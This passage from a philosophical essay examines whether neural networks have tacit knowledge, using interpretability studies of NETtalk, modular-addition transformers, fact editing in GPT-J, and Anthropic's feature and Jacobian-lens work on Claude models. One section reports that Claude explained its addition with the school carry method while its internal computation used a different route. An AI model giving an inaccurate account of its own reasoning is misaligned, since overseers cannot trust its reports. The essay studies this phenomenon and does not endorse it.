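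Ohm's law does this for the circuit network. Suppose someone asks why the network answers that the current falls when the resistance rises and the voltage stays the same. A list of several hundred changes in the units would show how it reached that answer on one occasion. The units change partly at random, so the route varies, but the law explains why the network still reaches the same answer and why another well-built network would reach it too. The law can explain this because the states that best satisfy the network's constraints are those that obey it. But it can't explain which mistake the network makes when it runs out of time, because that explanation requires the constraints themselves.

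Clark describes the usual connectionist view, which he traces to Smolensky, as "Newtonian". On this view, a conventional competence theory describes an idealised part of what a network does, but the network does not do this by knowing the theory, either explicitly or tacitly. Davies's denial is less absolute. He would say that the network has tacit knowledge of the theory to the extent that its causal structure approximates the right one.

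Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, actually embodies the knowledge in the competence theory. Smolensky's article contains a possible example. He thinks a network with enough language could store a rule such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity, retrieve it when the condition arose, and carry it out. With practice, the network would stop using the explicit rule, much as a beginner does on becoming an expert, because its weights would produce the answer directly, before it had time to retrieve the rule.

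The doctoral dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998) similarly rejects the common suggestion that networks are set apart by their lack of explicit rules. It argues instead that they cannot implement tacit rules. Davies's conclusion is milder, and the network with two units for n and p suggests that "cannot" is too strong, at least in his sense of "tacit".

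Outputs alone may not show whether a network fits the Newtonian or the rogue account, because under ideal conditions both predict answers that follow the rule. But if one part of the network embodies the rule, damage to that part should disrupt the rule in all the cases it covers and leave the network's other ways of guessing intact. If the rule only summarises many overlapping constraints, damage should produce scattered errors that get gradually worse. The philosopher Céline Budding has since applied Davies's criterion to large language models, but such tests are much easier on a network with few enough parts to examine one by one.

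## What taking small networks apart has shown

Researchers have examined the hidden layers of NETtalk and of a small network that learned to add, and they understand the adding network far better.

### NETtalk's hidden layer

NETtalk resembles the talking network in Collins's argument. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave it 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, which represented stress and features of speech sounds. Training adjusted 18,629 weights and thresholds.

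In one experiment, NETtalk was trained on a transcript of 1,024 words of a child's informal speech. After 50 passes, it got about 95 per cent of the sounds right, and about 78 per cent in a further passage it had not been trained on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recordings made during training, which progress from random noise to babble, then to something like English double-talk, and finally to fairly good pronunciation.

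Sejnowski and Rosenberg then used cluster analysis to examine the hidden layer. Each input produces 80 hidden activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 80-dimensional space. Cluster analysis pairs the closest points, joins each pair to the nearest other pair, and continues until it has built a tree. Suppose there were only two hidden units, and "a" gave the activations (0.9, 0.2), "e" gave (0.8, 0.3), "t" gave (0.2, 0.7) and "d" gave (0.1, 0.8). "a" and "e" are about 0.14 apart, as are "t" and "d", but "a" is about 0.86 from "t". The method would join the two vowels and the two consonants before joining the pairs, without any information about which letters are vowels.

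The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, reports that NETtalk's tree also divided vowels from consonants, with finer branches for types of sound. He doesn't find this surprising, because training forces the output layer to group inputs by sound, and the hidden layer does part of that grouping first.

### Do the clusters cause anything?

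It is less clear whether the clusters help cause NETtalk's pronunciation or only summarise it. The weights and the 80 activations determine each sound. Investigators find clusters by comparing many inputs, but a single letter produces only one point in activation space. A sceptic can say that such networks work by brute association and that there is nothing more to explain.

Shea accepts that the wiring and weights determine what a network does. But networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights, so he thinks a list of weights is too specific to explain why they all succeed. Clusters might explain their shared success, because different networks can have the same clusters. They could also explain why a network gets new inputs right. Nearby points send similar signals to the next layer, so if a new word's letters produce points in the same clusters as the letters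 of the training words, the network will process it much like those words.

This makes it plausible that clusters matter, but the distance between two activation patterns is an imperfect guide to how differently they affect the output. Suppose one hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 0 and another has an outgoing weight of 1. The points (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) are far apart, and a cluster analysis could put them on different branches, yet both send 0.5 to the next layer. To show that the division between vowels and consonants matters, an investigator would have to shift the activations for a vowel into the consonant cluster and check that the output changed accordingly.

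Philosophers also disagreed about whether positions in this space represent anything. Paul Churchland proposed that the relations among points partly determine what they represent, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore rejected the idea. Shea develops Churchland's approach by attributing content to clusters rather than single units. But even if he is right, "vowel" and "consonant" are only intermediate categories that NETtalk separates, and knowing about them doesn't explain how it gets from the letters of "cough" to the sounds.

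### Adding numbers by rotating them

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to do this kind of addition. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, turns each input symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding. A component called attention then combines information from different positions in the input, and layers of hidden units process the result.

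Their main network had four attention heads, which work in parallel, and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nobody had programmed the network with a method for adding. Nanda and colleagues found that its embedding places the numbers around circles, though not in their usual order. On one circle, each number is 14 steps further round than the number before it, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn. The number 60 is therefore at 60 × 14 = 840 steps, or seven full turns and 49 steps. Likewise, 70 is at step 76. Adding 49 and 76 gives 125, or one full turn and 12 steps. This is the position of 17, because 17 × 14 = 238, or two full turns and 12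 steps.

The embedding stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so the network has to add the angles indirectly. It does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Here x is the angle for 60, about 156°, and y is the angle for 70, about 242°:

cos(x + y) = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.79

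sin(x + y) = (0.405)(−0.468) + (−0.914)(−0.884) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of about 38°, the angle for 17.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 is only one step away on this circle and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on four more circles, with spacings of 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps, and adds up the scores.

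| Spacing of the circle | Score for 17 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The real network gives the circles somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same. Only the right answer does well on every circle, though wrong answers can do well on some.

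### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues got their first clue from a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them, which are the spacings of the five circles. Two of the attention heads multiplied waves together, as the identities require, and the other two mainly amplified them. A simple formula with waves of one frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units.

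Like the clusters in NETtalk, these regularities could be by-products. So Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which means removing part of a network, or replacing it with something simpler, to see what happens. They were testing a claim about a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that carries out one identifiable computation. If the claim is right, removing the circuit should ruin the network's performance, and removing everything else should do little harm.

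The circuit appears in the hidden layer as ten patterns of activation, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies. The loss in the table below is a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability, so lower is better. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
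| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

This is much better evidence than cluster analysis gave for NETtalk, because the account predicted the effects of changes inside the network. Four more networks that started from other random weights also turned out to use the same method, with different frequencies.

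By Davies's criterion, the network comes close to having tacit knowledge of the trigonometric method, because it uses the same few patterns in all 12,769 sums. Each pattern is spread over many units, so a distributed representation can support systematic processing in a trained network as well as in a hand-made one. The network does not have tacit knowledge of the method people normally use, adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, because no part of it does the subtracting.

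The circuit also explains the sudden jump in accuracy. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using those frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circuit formed gradually, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Then weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing weights towards 0, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Bocharova's network for odd and even sums also seemed to learn suddenly, but in the adding network, at least, most of the change happened before accuracy jumped.

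### Different algorithms for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn another method. They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the centre, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. The pair 7 and 9 has the same sum, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All the pairs with this sum have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so a network using the Pizza can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

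The Pizza method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. The sums of nearly opposite pairs are also hard to tell apart. Trained networks get round this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

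A network's design affects which method it learns. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute. As Zhong and colleagues reduced the role of attention, networks shifted from learning the Clock to learning the Pizza, and some seemed to combine the two.

Trained networks can therefore give the same answers by different means, as the two hand-made exclusive-or networks do. But the difference can still show in their scores. A Pizza network's scores favor its answer less strongly when the two input numbers are far apart on its circles, while a Clock network's scores show no such drop.

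McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single method, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other candidate fits both remainders. The modulus 113 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller divisors like this, but each circle favours some answers over others, and together the circles single out one. If this account is right, the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and measurements on many networks agreed with that prediction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that the networks compute the same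 geometrical function through different intermediate steps.

The two views are compatible. Clock and Pizza differ in how they combine two positions on a circle, but both work by combining many imperfect clues. An emergentist could call this strategy higher-level organisation, and it cannot be seen in a list of weights. But McCracken and colleagues found it by studying what individual units respond to and proving what follows from that, which is the kind of explanation a reductionist would want.

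### How complete is the explanation?

Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier work described what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. In their account of Pizza networks, each hidden unit acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and the total approximates the score that the Pizza method needs.

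In their main example, this approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent when they checked it on every input. But when they used their interpretation to limit the error without running every input, the lowest limit they could prove was 48 to 70 per cent. They attributed the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network computes the estimate. They also trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every hidden unit had the matching input and output frequencies that the account requires.

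The original account also describes a slightly idealised network. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the formula captured 95 per cent of the variation in the scores and had a lower loss than the network. In Smolensky's terms, the formula describes the network's competence better than its performance, and describing the performance still requires the weights. The missing 5 per cent, which Lowney might call a residue, can be calculated by anyone from the complete record, and removing it makes the network slightly better at addition.

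Many other networks that do the same sums have no explanation this good. The embedding formed circles in only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and in 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those networks' algorithms for later study.

An explanation can also look good and be wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation account from modular addition to related tasks, including combining permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later took apart networks that had learned to combine permutations under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit.

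### Tasks without a compact rule

People worked out what the adding network's parts do, although no programmer had chosen its method. This is a clear case of what Collins calls explanation, which a copy of the network's weights could not have provided. It also counts against the idea that hidden layers are always too tangled to decompose.

But the task suited the investigators unusually well. Every sum has one right answer, a computer can check all 12,769 of them, and mathematicians already used waves and rotations to study this kind of arithmetic. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images, which shows that the method isn't limited to small transformers, although the task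 was again modular addition.

Explaining a network can depend on having the right concept, as work on multiplication shows. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that investigators were using the wrong kind of Fourier transform, and that the networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, a few frequencies are again enough.

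This partly supports the stronger version of Lowney's argument, that people may lack the concept they need to explain a hidden unit. But in this case mathematicians already had the concept, and someone eventually thought to use it.

Some tasks may have no such concept. English spelling has regularities, but nobody can derive the sounds of "cough", "though" and "through" from one short rule, so a full explanation of a network like NETtalk would probably have to include many facts about particular words. At the extreme, suppose a network memorises a random answer for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. Writing down those answers takes about 87,000 binary digits, and in general there is no shorter description. An account of this network could still be explicit, but it would contain a very long list and no insight comparable to "it adds by rotating".

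Something similar happened in the adding network, which after 1,400 passes had memorised its training pairs but was not yet using the rotation method. Nanda and colleagues explain how weight decay later removed the memorised answers, but give no comparable account of how the network had produced them.

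## What interventions on large language models have shown

A large language model has too many parts to examine one by one, but researchers can alter its weights or activations at will and see how its answers change. Evans could only suggest looking at learning and brain injury for such evidence about human speakers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues from such experiments that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, although Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could strictly have it.

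### Budding's three conditions

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Budding imagines a small model that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". She treats the fact that the tower is in Paris as a rule that covers every prompt whose answer depends on it. The model tacitly knows the fact if its answers to all these prompts share an internal cause. It doesn't tacitly know the fact if it has memorised a separate answer for each prompt, like the machine with 100 cards.

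Her first condition, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs represent something. She thinks language models meet it because the words they receive and produce conventionally refer to things. This condition is easy to meet. Network A meets it once somebody stipulates that 1 stands for "true", whatever happens between input and output.

Davies thought networks fail the second condition, syntactic structure, because patterns like Smolensky's for coffee vary with context and so have no strictly shared property. Budding replaces the shared property with similarity. A transformer's embedding layer gives words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this is enough to send similar inputs through similar processing.

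A transformer's first layer, the embedding layer, holds little more than the identity of the word at each position, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. "Coffee" therefore starts out with much the same pattern in "a cup of coffee" and "a coffee tree", and this common pattern comes close to the shared property that Davies required. But nothing in the first layer connects "the Eiffel Tower" with "the tallest iron landmark in France", so if the model treats the two phrases alike, later layers must connect them.

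One of their experiments suggests how later layers could do it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, varying it from entirely one country to entirely the other. In the early layers, the model's activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activations stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So a model can turn a matter of degree into something close to a yes-or-no property, which is what Davies's condition requires. But the experiment did not compare the patterns for one country in different contexts.

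Davies and Budding may disagree less about this condition than they seem to. Davies says distributed networks have tacit knowledge only approximately, and Budding relaxes the condition so that an approximate match counts. Whether these networks have tacit knowledge therefore depends mostly on her third condition, causal systematicity.

### Editing a single fact

Here Budding relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They first looked for where the model stored a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", corrupted its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Hidden units in the model's middle layers turned out to be important.

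Meng and colleagues then changed the weights there. They treated a layer as a store that receives a key, such as a pattern for the Eiffel Tower, and returns a value, which is a pattern for what the model has learned about it. In the simplest version of such an edit, k is the key for the Eiffel Tower, v is its old value, and v* is a value that makes the model answer "Rome". For any key q, the edited layer gives:

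new value for q = old value for q + (v* − v) × (k·q)/(k·k)

Here k·q means the sum of the products of matching entries. If k is (1, 0) and a different wording of the prompt produces the key (0.9, 0.1), that wording gets 90 per cent of the change, which is probably enough to switch its answer to "Rome". If the key for the Brandenburg Gate is (0.1, 0.9), it gets only 10 per cent, and the model will probably still put the gate in Berlin. (The formula that Meng and colleagues used also takes account of the other keys the layer usually receives.)

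Budding reports that the edits generally carried over to other wordings and left most unrelated facts alone. After an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also generated text saying that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A model that had memorised its answers separately would have given a new answer only to the edited prompt. Both results had exceptions, as one would expect if the same weights take part in many facts. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

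The edit to GPT-J doesn't show that a single state had been producing "Paris" for all the wordings beforehand, because the edit could have added a new common cause. Suppose an engineer fits the front of the list machine with a device that detects the name "a" and makes the machine print "Jim" in place of "John". One change now alters ten translations, but the machine still has a separate card for each. The edit to GPT-J does show that the middle layers have similar patterns when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, since otherwise it would not have affected the other wordings. That supports Budding's second condition.

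Budding also cites a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. An edit anywhere along the path to the output can change the output, so a successful edit does not show that the fact originated there. Budding suggests that several layers may do similar work and that a fact may be spread over more than one of them. Davies's criterion allows for this, because a common cause need not be in one place. But in that case neither the tracing nor the editing has identified the cause.

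A better test would leave the weights unchanged, replace one internal state with another, and check whether the model's later computations follow correctly from the new state. Researchers at Anthropic have since done experiments like this.

### Splitting activations into features

Before researchers can replace a state, they have to find it. A single hidden unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, and one likely reason is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units could represent three concepts:

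- Texas: (1, 0)
- capital city: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit takes part in all three patterns, so its value alone reveals little. But the pattern (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the patterns for Texas and capital city. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split activations in this way. It rewrites each pattern as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which researchers call features, plus whatever is left over:

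activations = feature 1 + feature 2 + … + remainder

If the activations were really (0.6, 0.8), the same two features would leave a remainder of (0.1, −0.07). Researchers label the autoencoder's features themselves, by looking at the texts in which each one is active.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related kind of network to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The network's 30 million features stood in for the model's hidden units. The team drew a graph for each prompt they studied, showing how the features influenced each other and the answer. They left out weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings. Then they changed some of the features in the original model to test whether the effects matched the graph.

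Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Because the Oakland prompt also leads to Sacramento, the California features might have already encoded part of that answer. But the result is what one would expect if the model gets from a state to its capital in the same way for both states.

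### Adding 36 and 59

The same method showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. Another path dealt only with the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The model therefore has a small memorised table for last digits, as many people do, but combines it with an estimate in a way that schools don't teach.

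The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts with no sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

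By Davies's criterion, this is good evidence that the model tacitly knows one entry in the addition table, since the same cause operates in cases that look nothing alike. It is not evidence that the model tacitly knows the addition method taught in school, because nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before.

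In one way, the model does more than it can tell, because it can add but its own account does not describe how it does so. The people in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment also responded to something they couldn't report, but they had no account to give, whereas the model gave a fluent and mistaken one. Lindsey and colleagues explain this by the different ways the model learned the two abilities. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and nothing in that process required the explanations to match what happened inside it.

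The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "what caused your answer?" or "how can you justify it?" What the model wrote is correct as a justification. A person who knows by heart that 6 × 7 is 42 might likewise respond to the question by adding up six sevens.

The model failed to explain how it adds, but the researchers could explain it, just as Polanyi could give a formula for balancing on a bicycle that few cyclists know. Collins would therefore call the skill explicable for the researchers, while denying that the model knows anything. The example is awkward for Lowney because the researchers found the method in the hidden layers, where he thinks we should look for the tacit residue. His argument needs that residue to be something every account leaves out.

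### Finding what a model could say

If a model's explanations are unreliable, one might still ask which of its internal states it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these states with a method that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in its activations would change the activations of the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

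J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(this layer's activations)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final layer into a choice of word, gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

Because the effects are averaged across texts, a pattern that makes the model output "eight" only when the text is about spiders' legs will have little effect on "eight", while a pattern that tends to make it output "spider" in all sorts of texts will have a large effect on "spider". The words with the highest scores are therefore ones that the model is ready to output when the context suits them, even if its next word will be something else.

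For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer mentions spiders, but "spider" scored high in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step. The answer changed as intended in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

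Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is much like changing the word machine's entry for one name. They asked a model for France's capital, main language and continent. For each question, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

An engineer could not get this result by adding something like the device that prints "Jim", because the change contained no instructions about capitals or languages. Unaltered parts of the model must have used the new pattern to find each answer. This is better evidence of a common cause than the edits to GPT-J provided.

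But when the researchers tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It was most reliable for countries and did poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original word's pattern was weak before the exchange. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its patterns for them may not match the patterns for the number words. Budding's claim therefore has good support for facts about countries, but this experiment does not settle whether it holds for small numbers.

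### What a model uses without saying

Other experiments in the same study suggest that the behaviors that depend on a fact do not all have a single cause. The researchers gave the model short passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Results were similar across eight passages in different languages.

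The model therefore used one state to name the language and at least one other to write in it. In Davies's terms, it was systematic across questions about the language, but not across all the behavior that depended on the passage being in Spanish. Whether a model tacitly knows a fact can therefore depend on which of its abilities we consider.

Line lengths provide an even clearer example. A model that continues a text with short lines must track each line's length. While it did this, no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed its answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

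The patterns for sayable words never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it became much worse at translating and writing sonnets. When the researchers suppressed the patterns across a wide band of layers, it got almost every question with an unspoken middle step wrong. Its performance on mathematical problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

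This looks more like tacit knowing than anything in NETtalk or the adding network. The model relies on the length of a line to write the text, much as someone using a stick relies on the jerks against their palm. A large amount of its processing affects what it writes, but the model apparently cannot report that processing as it stands.

Polanyi thought that clues resist explanation because people who turn their attention to a clue stop relying on it in the same way. This reason does not carry over to the model, which seems to produce a second version of its count, in words, when a question makes the count reportable. Researchers could still identify what the model was using but not saying in this case, because they had already found representations of line length in language models.

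The evidence for this division comes mainly from Anthropic's work on its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of conscious access in the brain inspired the study, wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. A post called *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to transformers that reuse the same layers. The small example helps check the lens, but it is much weaker evidence about how Claude divides its work.

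### What the methods leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their work on rhyming poems, for instance, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the cases. They could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme in the other cases or their dictionary lacked features for the planned words.

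The gaps exist partly because the features don't reproduce the model's activations exactly. Each graph therefore also contains "error nodes", which make up the difference and which researchers can calculate but can't interpret. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what the model does with information from an earlier word, but not why it used that word rather than another.

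The remainder depends on the dictionary, so it may not be the tacit residue that Lowney expects. In the example with two units, the leftover (0.1, −0.07) might belong to a fourth concept that nobody included, combine small contributions from many concepts, or mean nothing that anyone could name. Lowney would need a reason to think that no dictionary could account for it, and Collins would need one to think that some dictionary could and that people would understand the result. The figure of a quarter of prompts comes from researchers' first attempts with one kind of dictionary, so it is not much evidence for either view.

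The Jacobian lens has different gaps. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how a concept gets into a form the model can put into words, or whether the lens misses something in the first third of the layers, where it finds almost nothing. They could not make sense of some of its lists, which could be noise, concepts that have no one-word name, or something real that they failed to recognise.

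That last possibility is the one relevant to Lowney's stronger argument, that people may lack the concepts they need. Budding distinguishes structures that are tacit because they take a lot of work to identify from those that are tacit because nobody could describe their meaning even in principle. The facts in GPT-J, if Meng and colleagues identified them correctly, are tacit only in the first sense. She adds that whether a structure is tacit in the second sense also depends on who is describing it, because technical terms might describe well a structure that everyday words do not fit. An unreadable list from the lens therefore shows that present observers have no description for the structure, but leaves open whether anyone could come up with one.

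The two Anthropic studies also differ in ambition. Lindsey and colleagues set out to reverse engineer the model, but they call their method a stepping stone and doubt that its features are the right units in the long run. They also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The 2026 study aims for less than a full account of how a model works. It concentrates on the small part of a model's activity that the model could put into words, and it presents the lens as a supplement to other tools, one that takes few resources to use.

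The most consistent finding of the 2025 study was that the model is complicated even when the task is simple. Lindsey and colleagues write that people can apparently describe its mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Collins could say that such a graph would still make the model explicable, because somebody could check its ordinary causes one at a time. But nobody could take in the whole graph, and the simplified version people can follow, in which Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin, leaves out most of the causes.

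## Mathematical limits on explaining a network

Collins grants that the practical barriers to reading a string may be almost insurmountable, but he ignores them when deciding what is explicable. He could therefore accept that nobody can take in a language model's whole causal graph and still call the model explicable in principle. But "in principle" could mean that the complete record determines the explanation, that some finite procedure would eventually find it, that a real computer could find it in a reasonable time, or that a person could understand it.

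The first two are easy to accept for networks that run on digital computers, because such a network has finitely many parts and an investigator with unlimited time could test every combination of them. The other two depend on how much computation is needed.

In some cases, Collins does consider how much effort an explanation would take. When he says that we cannot foresee how to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, he is talking about what people can expect to achieve, not what is logically possible. If he applied the same standard to networks, the effort needed to explain them would matter.

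### Searching for a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the time needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. In one of their basic problems, someone supplies a network M, an input x and a maximum size u. The task is to find a set C of at most u units for which

C(x) = M(x)

or to report that there isn't one. Here C(x) is the output when the units in C run without the rest of the network. This is the local version of the problem. In the global version, C must match M on every possible input. The limit on size matters because the whole network always matches itself.

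The obvious method is to try every subset of the network's components.

| Components | Subsets | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10^15 | About 13 days |
| 300 | About 2.0 × 10^90 | About 6 × 10^73 years |

A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. There are about 10^614 ways to order 300 names, but a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly because it doesn't try the orders one by one. There may be a similar shortcut for finding circuits.

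Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it. ("Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) But a method that could quickly find a circuit in any network that has one could also quickly solve a large family of famous problems in logic and scheduling. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The global version is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean considering every possible input.

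The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. On standard assumptions, no fast method always finds a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output.

Some easier problems can be solved quickly. An investigator can check units one at a time to find those that respond strongly to every input in one list and to none in another. It is also quick to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit known to be necessary to the circuit.

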